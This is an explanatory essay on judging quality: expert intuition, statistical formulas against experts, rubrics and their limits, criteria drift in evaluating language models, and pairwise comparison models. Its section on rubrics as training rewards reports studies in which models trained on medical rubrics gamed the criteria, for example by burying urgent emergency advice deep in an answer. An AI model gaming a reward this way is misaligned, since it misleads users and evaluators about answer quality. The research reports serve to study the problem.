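This didn't make them better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and the professionals couldn't press gently on the bump and watch its shape change, as they do at work when a bird is unclear. All five misjudged one female whose bump looked convex in the picture. They estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy in about ten weeks but had taken two to six years to reach their best, above 99%. Much of that extra time went on learning very rare types, which a one-page sheet would not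 cover.

Still, a short explanation supplied a large part of a skill that people had thought took years to acquire and could not be explained. The sexers' own reports were a poor guide to how much of their work could be explained. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a similar case in a neonatal intensive care unit. Nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of the cues they used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After a second study with nurses from another hospital, the cues became the basis of a training programme.

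Neither case refutes Sibley. Whether a chick is male is not an aesthetic question, and a single contrast in shape settles it for most chicks. The instructions told the novices what to look for, but they still had to recognise whether a given bump was round. Still, experts' inability to describe a quality doesn't show that it can't be described. An editor who can't say what good prose is may be able to explain in detail why she rejected a particular page.

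### Reasons that make judgement worse

An experiment with jam suggests being careful about asking every judge for her reasons, even if unstated skills can sometimes be put into words.

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, the five jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in *Consumer Reports* magazine. Seven trained tasters had supplied the ratings behind that ranking. Some students analysed why they felt as they did about the jams, and they agreed less with the experts than the other students did. The other students' preferences were very similar to the experts' ratings, according to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*.

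In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved students away from expert opinion, apparently in different ways. Looking for reasons can direct attention to poor criteria, and rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike than they are. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who made JoVE's demonstration of the jam study, add that people often don't know why they feel as they do, so they settle on noticeable details that sound sensible but don't matter.

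If someone asks the bilingual reader why she prefers the *rien de tel* version, she may say that *chez le médecin* is the normal French for "at the doctor's", while *dans le bureau du médecin* is clumsy. That is true and easy to explain, but it has little to do with the irony. If she then judges other versions by that reason, she may overrate *Une belle longue attente chez le médecin devrait calmer mes nerfs*, which corrects the clumsy phrase but is otherwise as stiff as before.

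One weakness of the jam result is that experts' ratings are only a stand-in for quality. A student who likes very sweet jam has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that changing one's mind after reflection is not in itself harmful, and that the new opinion might even be better informed. But they also found that people who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choices, a measure that does not depend on experts.

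Nor does the study show that it is better not to analyse. The tasters behind the ranking had trained for the work, and were presumably used to putting flavours into words. The students were inventing reasons on the spot and had nothing to test them against, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from an expert's markings and then checked whether it helped. (University markers who grade first and cite criteria afterwards at least keep improvised reasons from deciding the grade.)

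### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals who get it right. They expected to disagree when they wrote together, and found that they mostly didn't. Both accept the view of the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. They conclude that this kind of skill requires two conditions:

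1. The environment must be regular. It must contain cues that go reliably with what the judge wants to know, whether or not she can name them.
2. The judge must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions reasonably well. A stock picker fails the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

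Chick sexers meet the conditions about as well as anyone could. The anatomy is regular, and trainees sorted live birds that experts then checked. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each error. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and checked its sex organs, which settled the question as the key in Hume's barrel did.

The bilingual reader does well too, at least on the tweet. She has listened to French people complain for years, and someone who takes sarcasm literally usually finds out within seconds. But she may have no skill in predicting which translated novels people will still read in twenty years. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A reviewer of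 research plans may find out quickly when she misreads the statistics, but she learns only years later whether a project was worth doing, and she may never learn this about the projects she turned down.

The judge's confidence doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he continued to feel just as sure about each new candidate.

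Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists, but emerges only under conditions that can be specified. Another line of research reaches less favourable conclusions about experts.

### Formulas that beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review from 2000 that covered 136 such studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

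In these studies, a formula that only added up a few numbers usually did at least as well as experts who were free to weigh everything together. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on holistic judgement. The formula resembles a man Sibley imagined, who has no taste but works out rules for what other people call delicate. Sibley thought such a man would often say the right thing but would only be guessing.

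Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings that professors gave the same students a few years later, though he could compare only 23 students. Dawes then put each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and college's selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total correlated at 0.48 with the professors' ratings.

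Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did.

A formula can be more accurate than a judge even when it is fitted only to her own verdicts. Suppose an editor gives overall marks to a hundred translations and also scores each one for irony and fluency. A statistician finds the weights that best reproduce her overall marks, perhaps two parts irony to one part fluency, without knowing which marks were right. For new translations, the statistician applies those weights to her scores for irony and fluency and ignores her overall marks. Psychologists call this method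 "bootstrapping".

The formula can do better than the editor because she does not follow her own policy exactly. She may overvalue a fluent translation after three stiff ones in a row, or miss something late in the day that she would have noticed in the morning. The fitted weights reflect her usual policy without these variations.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, express this with a simple equation. Let *G* be how closely the judge's policy matches the best available one, *R*ₑ how predictable the outcome is from the cues, and *R*ₛ how consistently the judge follows her policy. If we leave aside information that the formula does not capture, then:

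- the judge's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ
- the accuracy of the formula fitted to her = *G* × *R*ₑ

Since nobody is perfectly consistent, *R*ₛ is below 1 and the formula is more accurate than the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth averaged results from 259 judgement tasks (the version published in 2008 has 249) and found values of 0.81 for *G*, 0.79 for *R*ₑ and 0.80 for *R*ₛ. These values imply an accuracy of 0.64 for the formula and 0.51 for the judge. The judges' actual average was slightly higher, at 0.55, partly because they sometimes used information that the researchers had not included. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews of this kind did not correct properly for measurement error and similar problems, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

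Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested whether the formula succeeds by capturing the judge's unspoken knowledge. They gave the cues random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. The table shows the average correlation with the correct answer in five data sets.

| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
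| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than either. So the judges' useful knowledge was mostly which cues mattered and in which direction. Their sense of how to weigh the cues against each other, which people tend to admire in an experienced judge, added very little.

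Kahneman and Klein point out that the outcomes in most of these tasks were hard to predict from any information. In such conditions, formulas outperform experts by using weak cues consistently, though the formulas are often wrong too. The studies did not show clinicians overlooking obvious and powerful signs. This is a fair defence of experts in regular environments, but it does not extend to admissions committees.

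### When there is no outcome to score against

In each of these studies, researchers could check the predictions against something, such as a later diagnosis, a grade or a date of death. Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the things needed to build and use such a formula. Translations and essays often lack one. When raters mark translations lower overall than on any separate criterion, as Van Doren and colleagues' raters did, nobody can say whether a formula averaging the criteria would be an improvement.

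This reply is weaker than it first appears, because equal weights and bootstrapping both give us a formula without needing an outcome. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* argues that fitted formulas improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and recommends them where information about the outcome is "missing or vague". Without an outcome we can't prove that the formula is better, but we still have a reason to expect it, since editors are presumably inconsistent about translations too.

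Some outcomes also depended on human judgement. At Oregon, the formula predicted professors' overall impressions of each student, with between five and six professors per student on average. Those professors had seen the students' work, while the committee had seen only application files. Predicting the professors' impressions was an achievement only if those impressions had some value.

A better reply concerns what the formula is adding up. Dawes's method works when each cue points the same way whatever the others are, so that higher test scores are always a good sign. Sibley's argument is that pale colours and regular metre do not behave like this, and neither does *rien de tel que*. A formula that counted such features directly would be in trouble. But Sibley's argument does not rule out adding up qualities that a person has already recognised, such as how much of the irony survives, because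 he deliberately set aside how such qualities bear on overall merit. These qualities usually do count in one direction. (There are exceptions: smooth French is a fault if the character speaks clumsy English.)

Judging quality still depends in large part on recognition. Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas had less of an advantage over human judges when the judges had to work out the cues for themselves than when they received the cues as numbers. Anyone who reads a translation has to work out the cues for themselves.

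Dawes describes a case where people divided the work in roughly this way. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet rated better at stopping people than the existing one and less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. The researchers didn't need data from shootings to fit the formula, but it depended entirely on the experts' ratings being sound.

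Judging more consistently does not correct a wrong criterion. An English speaker with a little school French favours whichever French translation looks most like the English original. A formula fitted to her verdicts would weight that resemblance heavily and apply it every time, even when she might have chosen the better translation by accident.

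## Written criteria and what they leave out

The formula that beat Dawes's admissions committee took its numbers from test scores and college records. A rubric is also a formula, but its author usually chooses the criteria and weights before seeing any of the work, and a grader has to supply the numbers by judgement.

### How a rubric produces a score

Sadler calls one common procedure "rate-weight-sum". The grader rates the work on each criterion, multiplies each rating by that criterion's weight, and adds the results. Suppose a teacher asks why the French Revolution became so violent and rates the answers from 0 to 10 on four criteria. One student offers a persuasive explanation in a badly organised essay with careless footnotes. Another gives a neat, accurate account of the violence but hardly explains why it happened.

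| Criterion | Weight | Essay that explains | Essay that recounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Evidence | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Structure | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Presentation | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total out of 100 | | 71 | 75 |

Most history teachers would prefer the essay that explains, because it answers the question, but the other essay gets the higher total. Adding the scores lets strengths on some criteria offset weaknesses on others, so tidy structure and footnotes make up for the missing explanation. Sadler thinks presentation should earn no marks when a work barely addresses the task.

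The teacher could change the weights. If argument counts for 5 and structure for 1, the better essay wins by 75 to 71. But suppose a third student writes a brilliant argument (10) based on mostly false evidence (2), with good structure (8) and presentation (9). Under the new weights, that essay gets 73 and beats the accurate account. The teacher could instead set minimum ratings for a top grade, say 6 each for argument and evidence and 4 each for structure and presentation. Only the essay that explains would meet them. Sadler suspects that experienced graders partly work this way without realising it, perhaps with different rules at different grades.

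Separate ratings also leave out how criteria combine. For example, evidence is worth more when it supports the argument, but separate ratings for evidence and argument don't show whether it does. Six criteria form 15 pairs that might interact this way, and more than 40 larger combinations.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler made six observations about how university teachers grade, and refined them in conversations with colleagues:

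1. Even with a rubric, graders work much as holistic markers do. They do not go through a piece once for each criterion, and they settle the ratings afterwards.
2. The overall impression and the total sometimes disagree. A brilliant essay may not be outstanding on every criterion, and an essay that does well on each may be mediocre. Many graders then adjust the ratings until the total matches the grade they believe in.
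3. Sometimes the grader knows the reason, which is that the work has an important quality missing from the list. If she counts it, she breaks the promise to students that only the listed criteria matter. If she ignores it, she gives a grade she thinks is wrong.
4. Criteria that looked separate run together in use. After rating the first few, a grader may find that they have already covered everything the later ones were meant to describe.
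5. Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work. Public rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection drawn from published lists had more than 50.
6. Graders often agree on the overall grade and disagree substantially about the separate ratings. Addition may explain some of this agreement, since many different sets of ratings produce a middling total.

Sadler's article shows that these happen but gives no figures for how often. He traces them all to what he calls **indeterminacy**, meaning that a fixed list of criteria and a rule for combining them cannot by themselves produce the right grade for every piece of work. Clearer wording would not fix this, because any list short enough to use leaves out something that will matter for some essay.

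He proposes a strict two-part test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. First, nobody should be able to find or construct an undoubtedly outstanding work that does not excel on all the criteria. Second, nobody should be able to find or construct a work that is strong on all of them but not good. If the history essay with the careless footnotes is as good as its teacher thinks, the list used to judge it fails the first part.

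A defender of the rubric could say that the teacher is wrong about that essay. In this case, the teacher can reply that the question asked why and only one student answered it. But a rubric could fail the test on one essay in a thousand and still be a good way to grade the rest.

Sadler knew that simple formulas had often matched or beaten experts, but he thought this research offered graders little. He argues that a rating for "coherence" is not a measurement and that no accepted principle governs the choice of weights. He also argues that graders have no outcome to check their grades against, but this problem applies equally to holistic grading. He does not defend traditional holistic grading either, and lists its known faults: a run of excellent essays makes the next one look worse, graders grow steadily harsher or more lenient, and what they know about a student affects the mark.

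### What lecturers do with the criteria

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each marked two of their own students' assignments. In almost every case, the lecturer judged the piece as a whole, and none gave marks to separate elements and then combined them.

Typically, a lecturer noticed a few features, placed the work in a grade band, and then looked for reasons to confirm or refine that grade. Some lecturers went from the band to a mark almost at once. One thought while reading an essay that it deserved an upper second, the second-highest class in British degrees. After finishing it, the lecturer said "now I'm wondering if there's a possibility that it's a First", and only then consulted the faculty's grade descriptions.

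Seven of the 12 lecturers mentioned criteria while marking, but only six used a written version to reach or check a grade. Five of those six worked in teacher training, where explicit criteria are routine. Only one lecturer looked over the criteria before starting. Lecturers who referred to them partway through tended to check whether something was present, such as a statement of the key concept, rather than how good it was.

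Two-thirds of the lecturers also compared the work with other students' work, although official guidance told them to judge it against fixed criteria. One decided after reading a weak second assignment that he had marked the first too low, and moved the marks further apart. (Giving each lecturer two assignments may have encouraged such comparisons.)

Bloxham and colleagues do not think the lecturers were being cynical. Criteria that help a marker choose between 58 and 62 are useful, even if she chose the grade band without them. But if she fills in the ratings to fit a grade she has already chosen, their agreement with that grade is no evidence that it is right, just as Roxanne could not test her fuel gauge against beliefs she got from reading it.

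The study is small, its volunteers came mostly from the humanities and education, and thinking aloud may change how people think. One experiment cited in the article found that thinking aloud drew people's attention to surface features of stories, though studies of school examiners found no significant effect on grades. A later study, *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, 2016), suggests that the variation comes from more than how assessors fill in forms. It examined which features 24 experienced assessors in four disciplines noticed when they distinguished between students' work. The assessors differed in the criteria they chose, how they ranked them, and how they scored the work on them.

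### Criteria that change during grading

A university teacher who discovers a missing criterion may feel bound by the old list, but a developer testing a language model can change it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched developers do this. They introduced the term **criteria drift** to describe how looking at outputs changes the criteria by which a person judges them.

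Their nine participants had all built products with language models. The researchers supplied a task in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to put together automatic checks for the model's answers. Software suggested criteria and wrote candidate checks. The participants marked a sample of answers good or bad, and the software chose the checks that best matched their marks.

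Five of the nine showed both kinds of drift that the researchers describe. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad answer, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns. At first they marked an answer bad if any entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

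The ban on hashtags caused similar trouble. Some answers listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and one participant began to wonder whether that was allowed, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others disagreed about what the ban meant, but this wasn't clear from its wording, and both received the same automatic check for the # symbol. The check suited the one who wanted Nike listed without the symbol, but not the one who didn't want Nike listed at all.

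Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging some outputs. Two participants graded a few answers before choosing any criteria and found this useful, but their criteria still drifted afterward. The researchers doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, and they compare the criteria to law, which courts keep refining as new cases arrive.

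Sessions of about an hour with nine people cannot show that criteria never settle. A developer who has read two thousand answers to the same request may learn nothing new from the next hundred. It is easier to accept the more modest conclusion that a list written before anyone has seen an output will probably need changing. Teachers have found the same, and often update a rubric when they see which mistakes students make.

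### Is drift learning or rationalisation?

A person whose criteria drift may be learning what she needs, getting used to what the system produces, or looking for a reason to pass an answer she likes. Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted criteria to better fit the model's behaviour, which is compatible with any of these explanations.

The proper-noun case is suspicious because the standard fell while the criterion stayed the same. The change might still be sensible if the lists feed a search tool, where an occasional stray word does little harm and "all" was too strict from the start. But if an encyclopedia will print the lists, "most" is too lenient however often the model makes the mistake. The participants were trying out software on someone else's task and had no such use in mind, so we can't tell from the study whether the lower standard was justified.

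One safeguard is to apply a changed criterion to every answer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research and law on grading legal answers, recommends fixing a rubric before grading starts. If the examiner later finds a defect in it, she should document the change, issue a new version, and regrade every script marked under the old one. Someone who changed a criterion to rescue a favourite answer would then have to apply it to all the others. Regrading does not catch a judge who lowers the standard for every answer.

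A better way to detect that would be to give one group of judges answers from a weak system and another group answers from a strong one, then ask both for their final criteria. If the judges were learning what the task requires, the two groups should end up with similar standards, even if they had noticed different mistakes. If they were adapting to the answers they saw, the group with the weak system would end up with lower standards. Changing the order of the answers would test whether the first few had too much influence, as they might for the client choosing a logo.

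Complaints from people who use the results could also provide evidence. If the revised criteria predict those complaints better than the old criteria did, the judge has probably learned something. Shankar and colleagues made none of these comparisons, so their study shows that criteria change but not that they improve.

Refusing to let criteria drift also causes problems. One participant twice marked an answer bad, without believing it was, just to be consistent with earlier marks. Those marks then influenced the choice of automatic checks.

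### Rubrics as tests and as training rewards

Rubrics have spread quickly in artificial intelligence despite these problems. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria (2026)* gives the usual reason, which is that evaluators want criteria that are explicit, can be checked separately, and give the same result when someone else applies them. Neither a single score nor unstructured human feedback provides this. HealthBench, for example, is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. An **autograder**, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, checks a response against the rubric for that conversation.

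Developers also train models on such scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had one language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer. The model in training produced 16 answers to each question, an autograder scored them, and the training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In one version, the reward was an ordinary weighted sum:

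reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall, such as misinformation, had a weight of 0.9. An answer that met two essential criteria and avoided a pitfall, but missed an important criterion, would score 2.9 out of 3.6, or about 0.81.

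Training with rubrics worked better than training with plain ratings. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, a model trained on an autograder's ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, and one trained on ratings that compared each answer with a reference answer scored 31.7%. A model trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9%, and one trained with rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which may favour models trained on them, but rubric training also led to smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions.

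Two of their other results fit Sadler's complaints. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics for particular questions. In the best version, the autograder read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating instead of adding up points.

Training also puts Sadler's test into practice, because a model trained to score well will tend to find answers that meet the criteria without being good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compared a model before and after training on medical rubrics. A panel of leading models preferred the trained version's answers on 85.8% of the prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained version's on 78.4% when not given it. Individual criteria were already being checked well in this run, so better checking would not have solved the problem. The rubrics had left out ways an answer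 can be bad, such as including irrelevant or imprecise material.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* found the same in medical consultations. After training on total points, the answers' coverage of the listed items rose by five points, while their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared two thousand characters in. That answer would get full credit under a rubric that only requires a mention of emergency care.

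The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, so they don't prove that the answers got worse. But burying urgent advice is plainly a fault. One response is to change the criteria deliberately during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons (2025)* describes a method that compares pairs of answers and adds criteria as new faults appear. One added criterion was against listing and specifying too much.

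### Small changes in wording

Sound criteria can still fail to control how a grader judges. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, researchers made natural-looking refinements to autograders' rubrics without changing the criteria. The autograders did as well as before on standard benchmarks, so the usual checks would not have flagged the edits. But in the targeted areas their accuracy fell by up to 27.9%, and models trained on the resulting judgements picked up the bias.

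Autograders can also fail to respond to large changes in the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)* reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the responses unchanged. A grader applying the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but the autograder reversed only 17% to 32% of them, depending on the model. Together these results suggest that an autograder's verdict may depend more on a rubric's phrasing, or on a general impression of the response, than on what the rubric means.

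Longer criteria don't necessarily make grading more accurate. *ResearchRubrics (2025)*, a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, found that autograders agreed better with people when the experts' criteria included a short example, such as the name of a relevant policy. Agreement fell by 15 to 20% when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

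If people recognise good work more easily than they describe it, a rubric's author could start with people's preferences and derive the criteria from them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, think language models write poor rubrics because the models describe good answers in general. Nearly every decent answer is clear and fairly complete, so these criteria do not separate two close candidates. A better criterion might be whether the answer includes a particular safety warning.

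One method starts with about 36,600 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that tell the two responses apart. The method then learns how much weight to give each criterion and which requests it applies to. It returns to the pairs it gets wrong or only narrowly right, makes them harder by generating plausible but worse answers, and looks for criteria that separate the harder pairs too. For a new request, it selects six criteria before seeing any response.

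Sun and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses whose superficial features often mislead a judge. An autograder picked the better response 59.0% of the time using rubrics it had written itself, 83.1% using rubrics written by people, and 82.8% using learned rubrics. The human-written rubrics were clearly better than the learned ones only on safety questions (92.5% against 83.8%), probably because people were better at foreseeing rare but serious problems.

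A criterion can separate good answers from bad ones in the data and still be the wrong criterion. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), nearly 18% of the criteria that researchers had selected because they worked well did not fit the meaning of the task.

Ordinary rubrics can miss qualities of expert prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of good academic papers and had language models write a replacement. They then scored both versions with rubrics that a language model had produced for each paper. The model's version scored higher every time.

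These rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. The models earned points by restating material from the whole paper in every section, while the human authors lost points for material they had deliberately left out. If the human authors' sections were in fact better, both parts of Sadler's test fail here.

Li and colleagues assumed that the human sections were better than the models', and repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the human sections would score higher. On papers not used in this process, the average score for human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the models' sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics gave credit for careful selection, economy, and keeping to the purpose of the section.

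Such rubrics may reward signs of human authorship rather than quality. To check, the researchers trained a model on the new rubrics and compared its sections with those of the untrained model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's sections 16 times and the untrained model's twice. They knew the subject well because they were judging sections of their own papers, but the method was also likely to suit their taste in academic prose.

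### The defence of rubrics

Unexplained verdicts also have faults, and the case for rubrics is strongest where someone has the right to challenge a grade. Law examinations are a good example because the answers are long, several solutions may be defensible, and a few points can affect a career.

Experts who grade such answers without a rubric disagree widely. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. In a German mock examination, 15 or 16 graders marked each script with a model solution but no point scheme, and their highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another mock examination, the spread was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. A narrower spread means a student's result depends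 less on who marks it, though it doesn't prove that the grades are more valid.

Rubrics also let other people audit the grading. They can check the standard, how the grader applied it to the student's work, and how the points became a grade, and they can object to any of these. A student who hears only that the essay "didn't come together" has little to contest. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, but not to a reason for every point. Students who know the criteria beforehand can also use them to plan and improve their work.

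The same openness limits favouritism. Grades in Germany's state law examinations differ by gender and by the origin of a candidate's name, and studies elsewhere have found that length and neat handwriting raise grades. A grader with a rubric can still favour a student, but she has to enter a rating that a colleague can compare with the script. This safeguard is much weaker if, like many of the lecturers, she chooses the grade first and fills in the ratings afterwards. Nagl would have an autograder quote a passage to justify each point and a program check that the passage exists, but someone would still have to decide whether the passage deserves the point.

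Finally, a list makes graders look for specific errors that a good overall impression can hide. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved, made altered versions of them, and asked autograders to score both. Autograders of every size picked out the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved most. (Translation evaluators rely heavily on lists of errors, as a later section describes.)

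A grader with a list of criteria can still give a fatal error too little weight. In a Polish study that Nagl reports, an autograder marked three model-written judgments from the examination for the public procurement appeals board. It had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. An examiner can decide in advance which errors should fail a script, but examiners disagree about this, and nobody tested whether such a rule would have caught these errors.

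Good answers that the examiner did not foresee are just as hard to mark. Suppose a case raises question A, worth four points, and question B, worth six, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate argues well that the answer to A is no, and stops. If the examiner marks her out of ten, she loses six points for omitting something her solution did not require. If he marks her out of four, she can earn full marks for a much shorter answer. He cannot tell from the rubric which is fair unless its author thought of the case. Nagl found no study that had tested an autograder of legal answers on such alternative solutions.

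Nagl still thinks rubrics should be the default where grades must be open to challenge, but says that working on rubric-based autograders may bias the review. For now, the review recommends autograders for practice feedback, benchmarks and assistance, with an examiner reading every script that counts. For qualities that the criteria miss, it suggests a compromise: the examiner could reserve up to a tenth of the points for something such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw, and award them only with a written reason.

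A reserve of that size would be enough to put the better of the two history essays first. If the four criteria counted for 90 points, the essay that explains would get 63.9 and the one that recounts would get 67.5. If the teacher then gave them 8 and 3 of the remaining 10 points, the essay that explains would win by 71.9 to 70.5. She would have to write down her reason, which is that only this essay explains why the Revolution became violent.

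## Comparing two outputs instead of scoring one

The teacher who preferred the history essay that explains had to adjust her points until the total matched her preference. She could have recorded only the preference. A **pairwise comparison** is one decision about which of two outputs is better, and **comparative judgement** builds a scale of quality from many such decisions. Some schools use it instead of marking, translation researchers judge systems side by side, and AI developers train models on people's comparisons.

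### From choices to a scale

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the underlying model in 1927. People struggle to rate the seriousness of a crime from 1 to 100, but they can usually say which of two crimes is worse. Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions vary around an average. Someone comparing two items picks whichever makes the stronger impression. The item with the higher average almost always wins if the averages are far apart, but loses fairly often if they are close. We can therefore use the share of wins to estimate how far apart the averages are.

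In the simplest version, the impressions follow a bell curve:

P(A beats B) = Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / *σ*)

Here *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵦ are the two averages, *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. An item whose average is one *σ* higher should win 84% of the time.

Many researchers now use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is easier to work with and gives nearly the same answers. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B, then:

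P(A beats B) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Only the difference between the strengths matters. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, because the odds that A beats B are *e* raised to the power *a* − *b*. Suppose translation A beats translation B in 75% of comparisons, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C in 75%. The differences in strength add up, so the odds multiply: 3 × 3 gives 9 to 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. (Thurstone's version gives 91%.)

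Judges don't have to compare A with C to get this prediction, which saves a lot of work because a hundred essays make 4,950 possible pairs and judges need to see only some of them. The prediction can also turn out wrong. If judges preferred A to C only 60% of the time, a single scale would describe their choices poorly.

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, these strengths make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. An item therefore rises further by beating strong opponents than by beating the same number of weak ones.

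### Order and distance, but no pass mark

The resulting scale gives an order and a set of distances. The distances measure how consistently judges prefer one item to another, which can differ from how much better it is. If two copies of a legal memo differ only in that one misspells the client's name in the first line, 95% of lawyers might prefer the clean copy. The odds are then 19 to 1, and the copies end up far apart on the scale. If one copy instead contains a subtle mistake about the law, perhaps only a third of the lawyers notice it and choose the other copy, while the rest choose at random. The correct copy then wins 67% of the time, at odds of 2 to 1, so the two copies end up closer together even though the mistake could lose the case.

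The scale also has no fixed zero, because adding ten to every strength leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. A set of five superb translations and a set of five hopeless ones can produce the same scale, so the top-ranked translation may still be hopeless.

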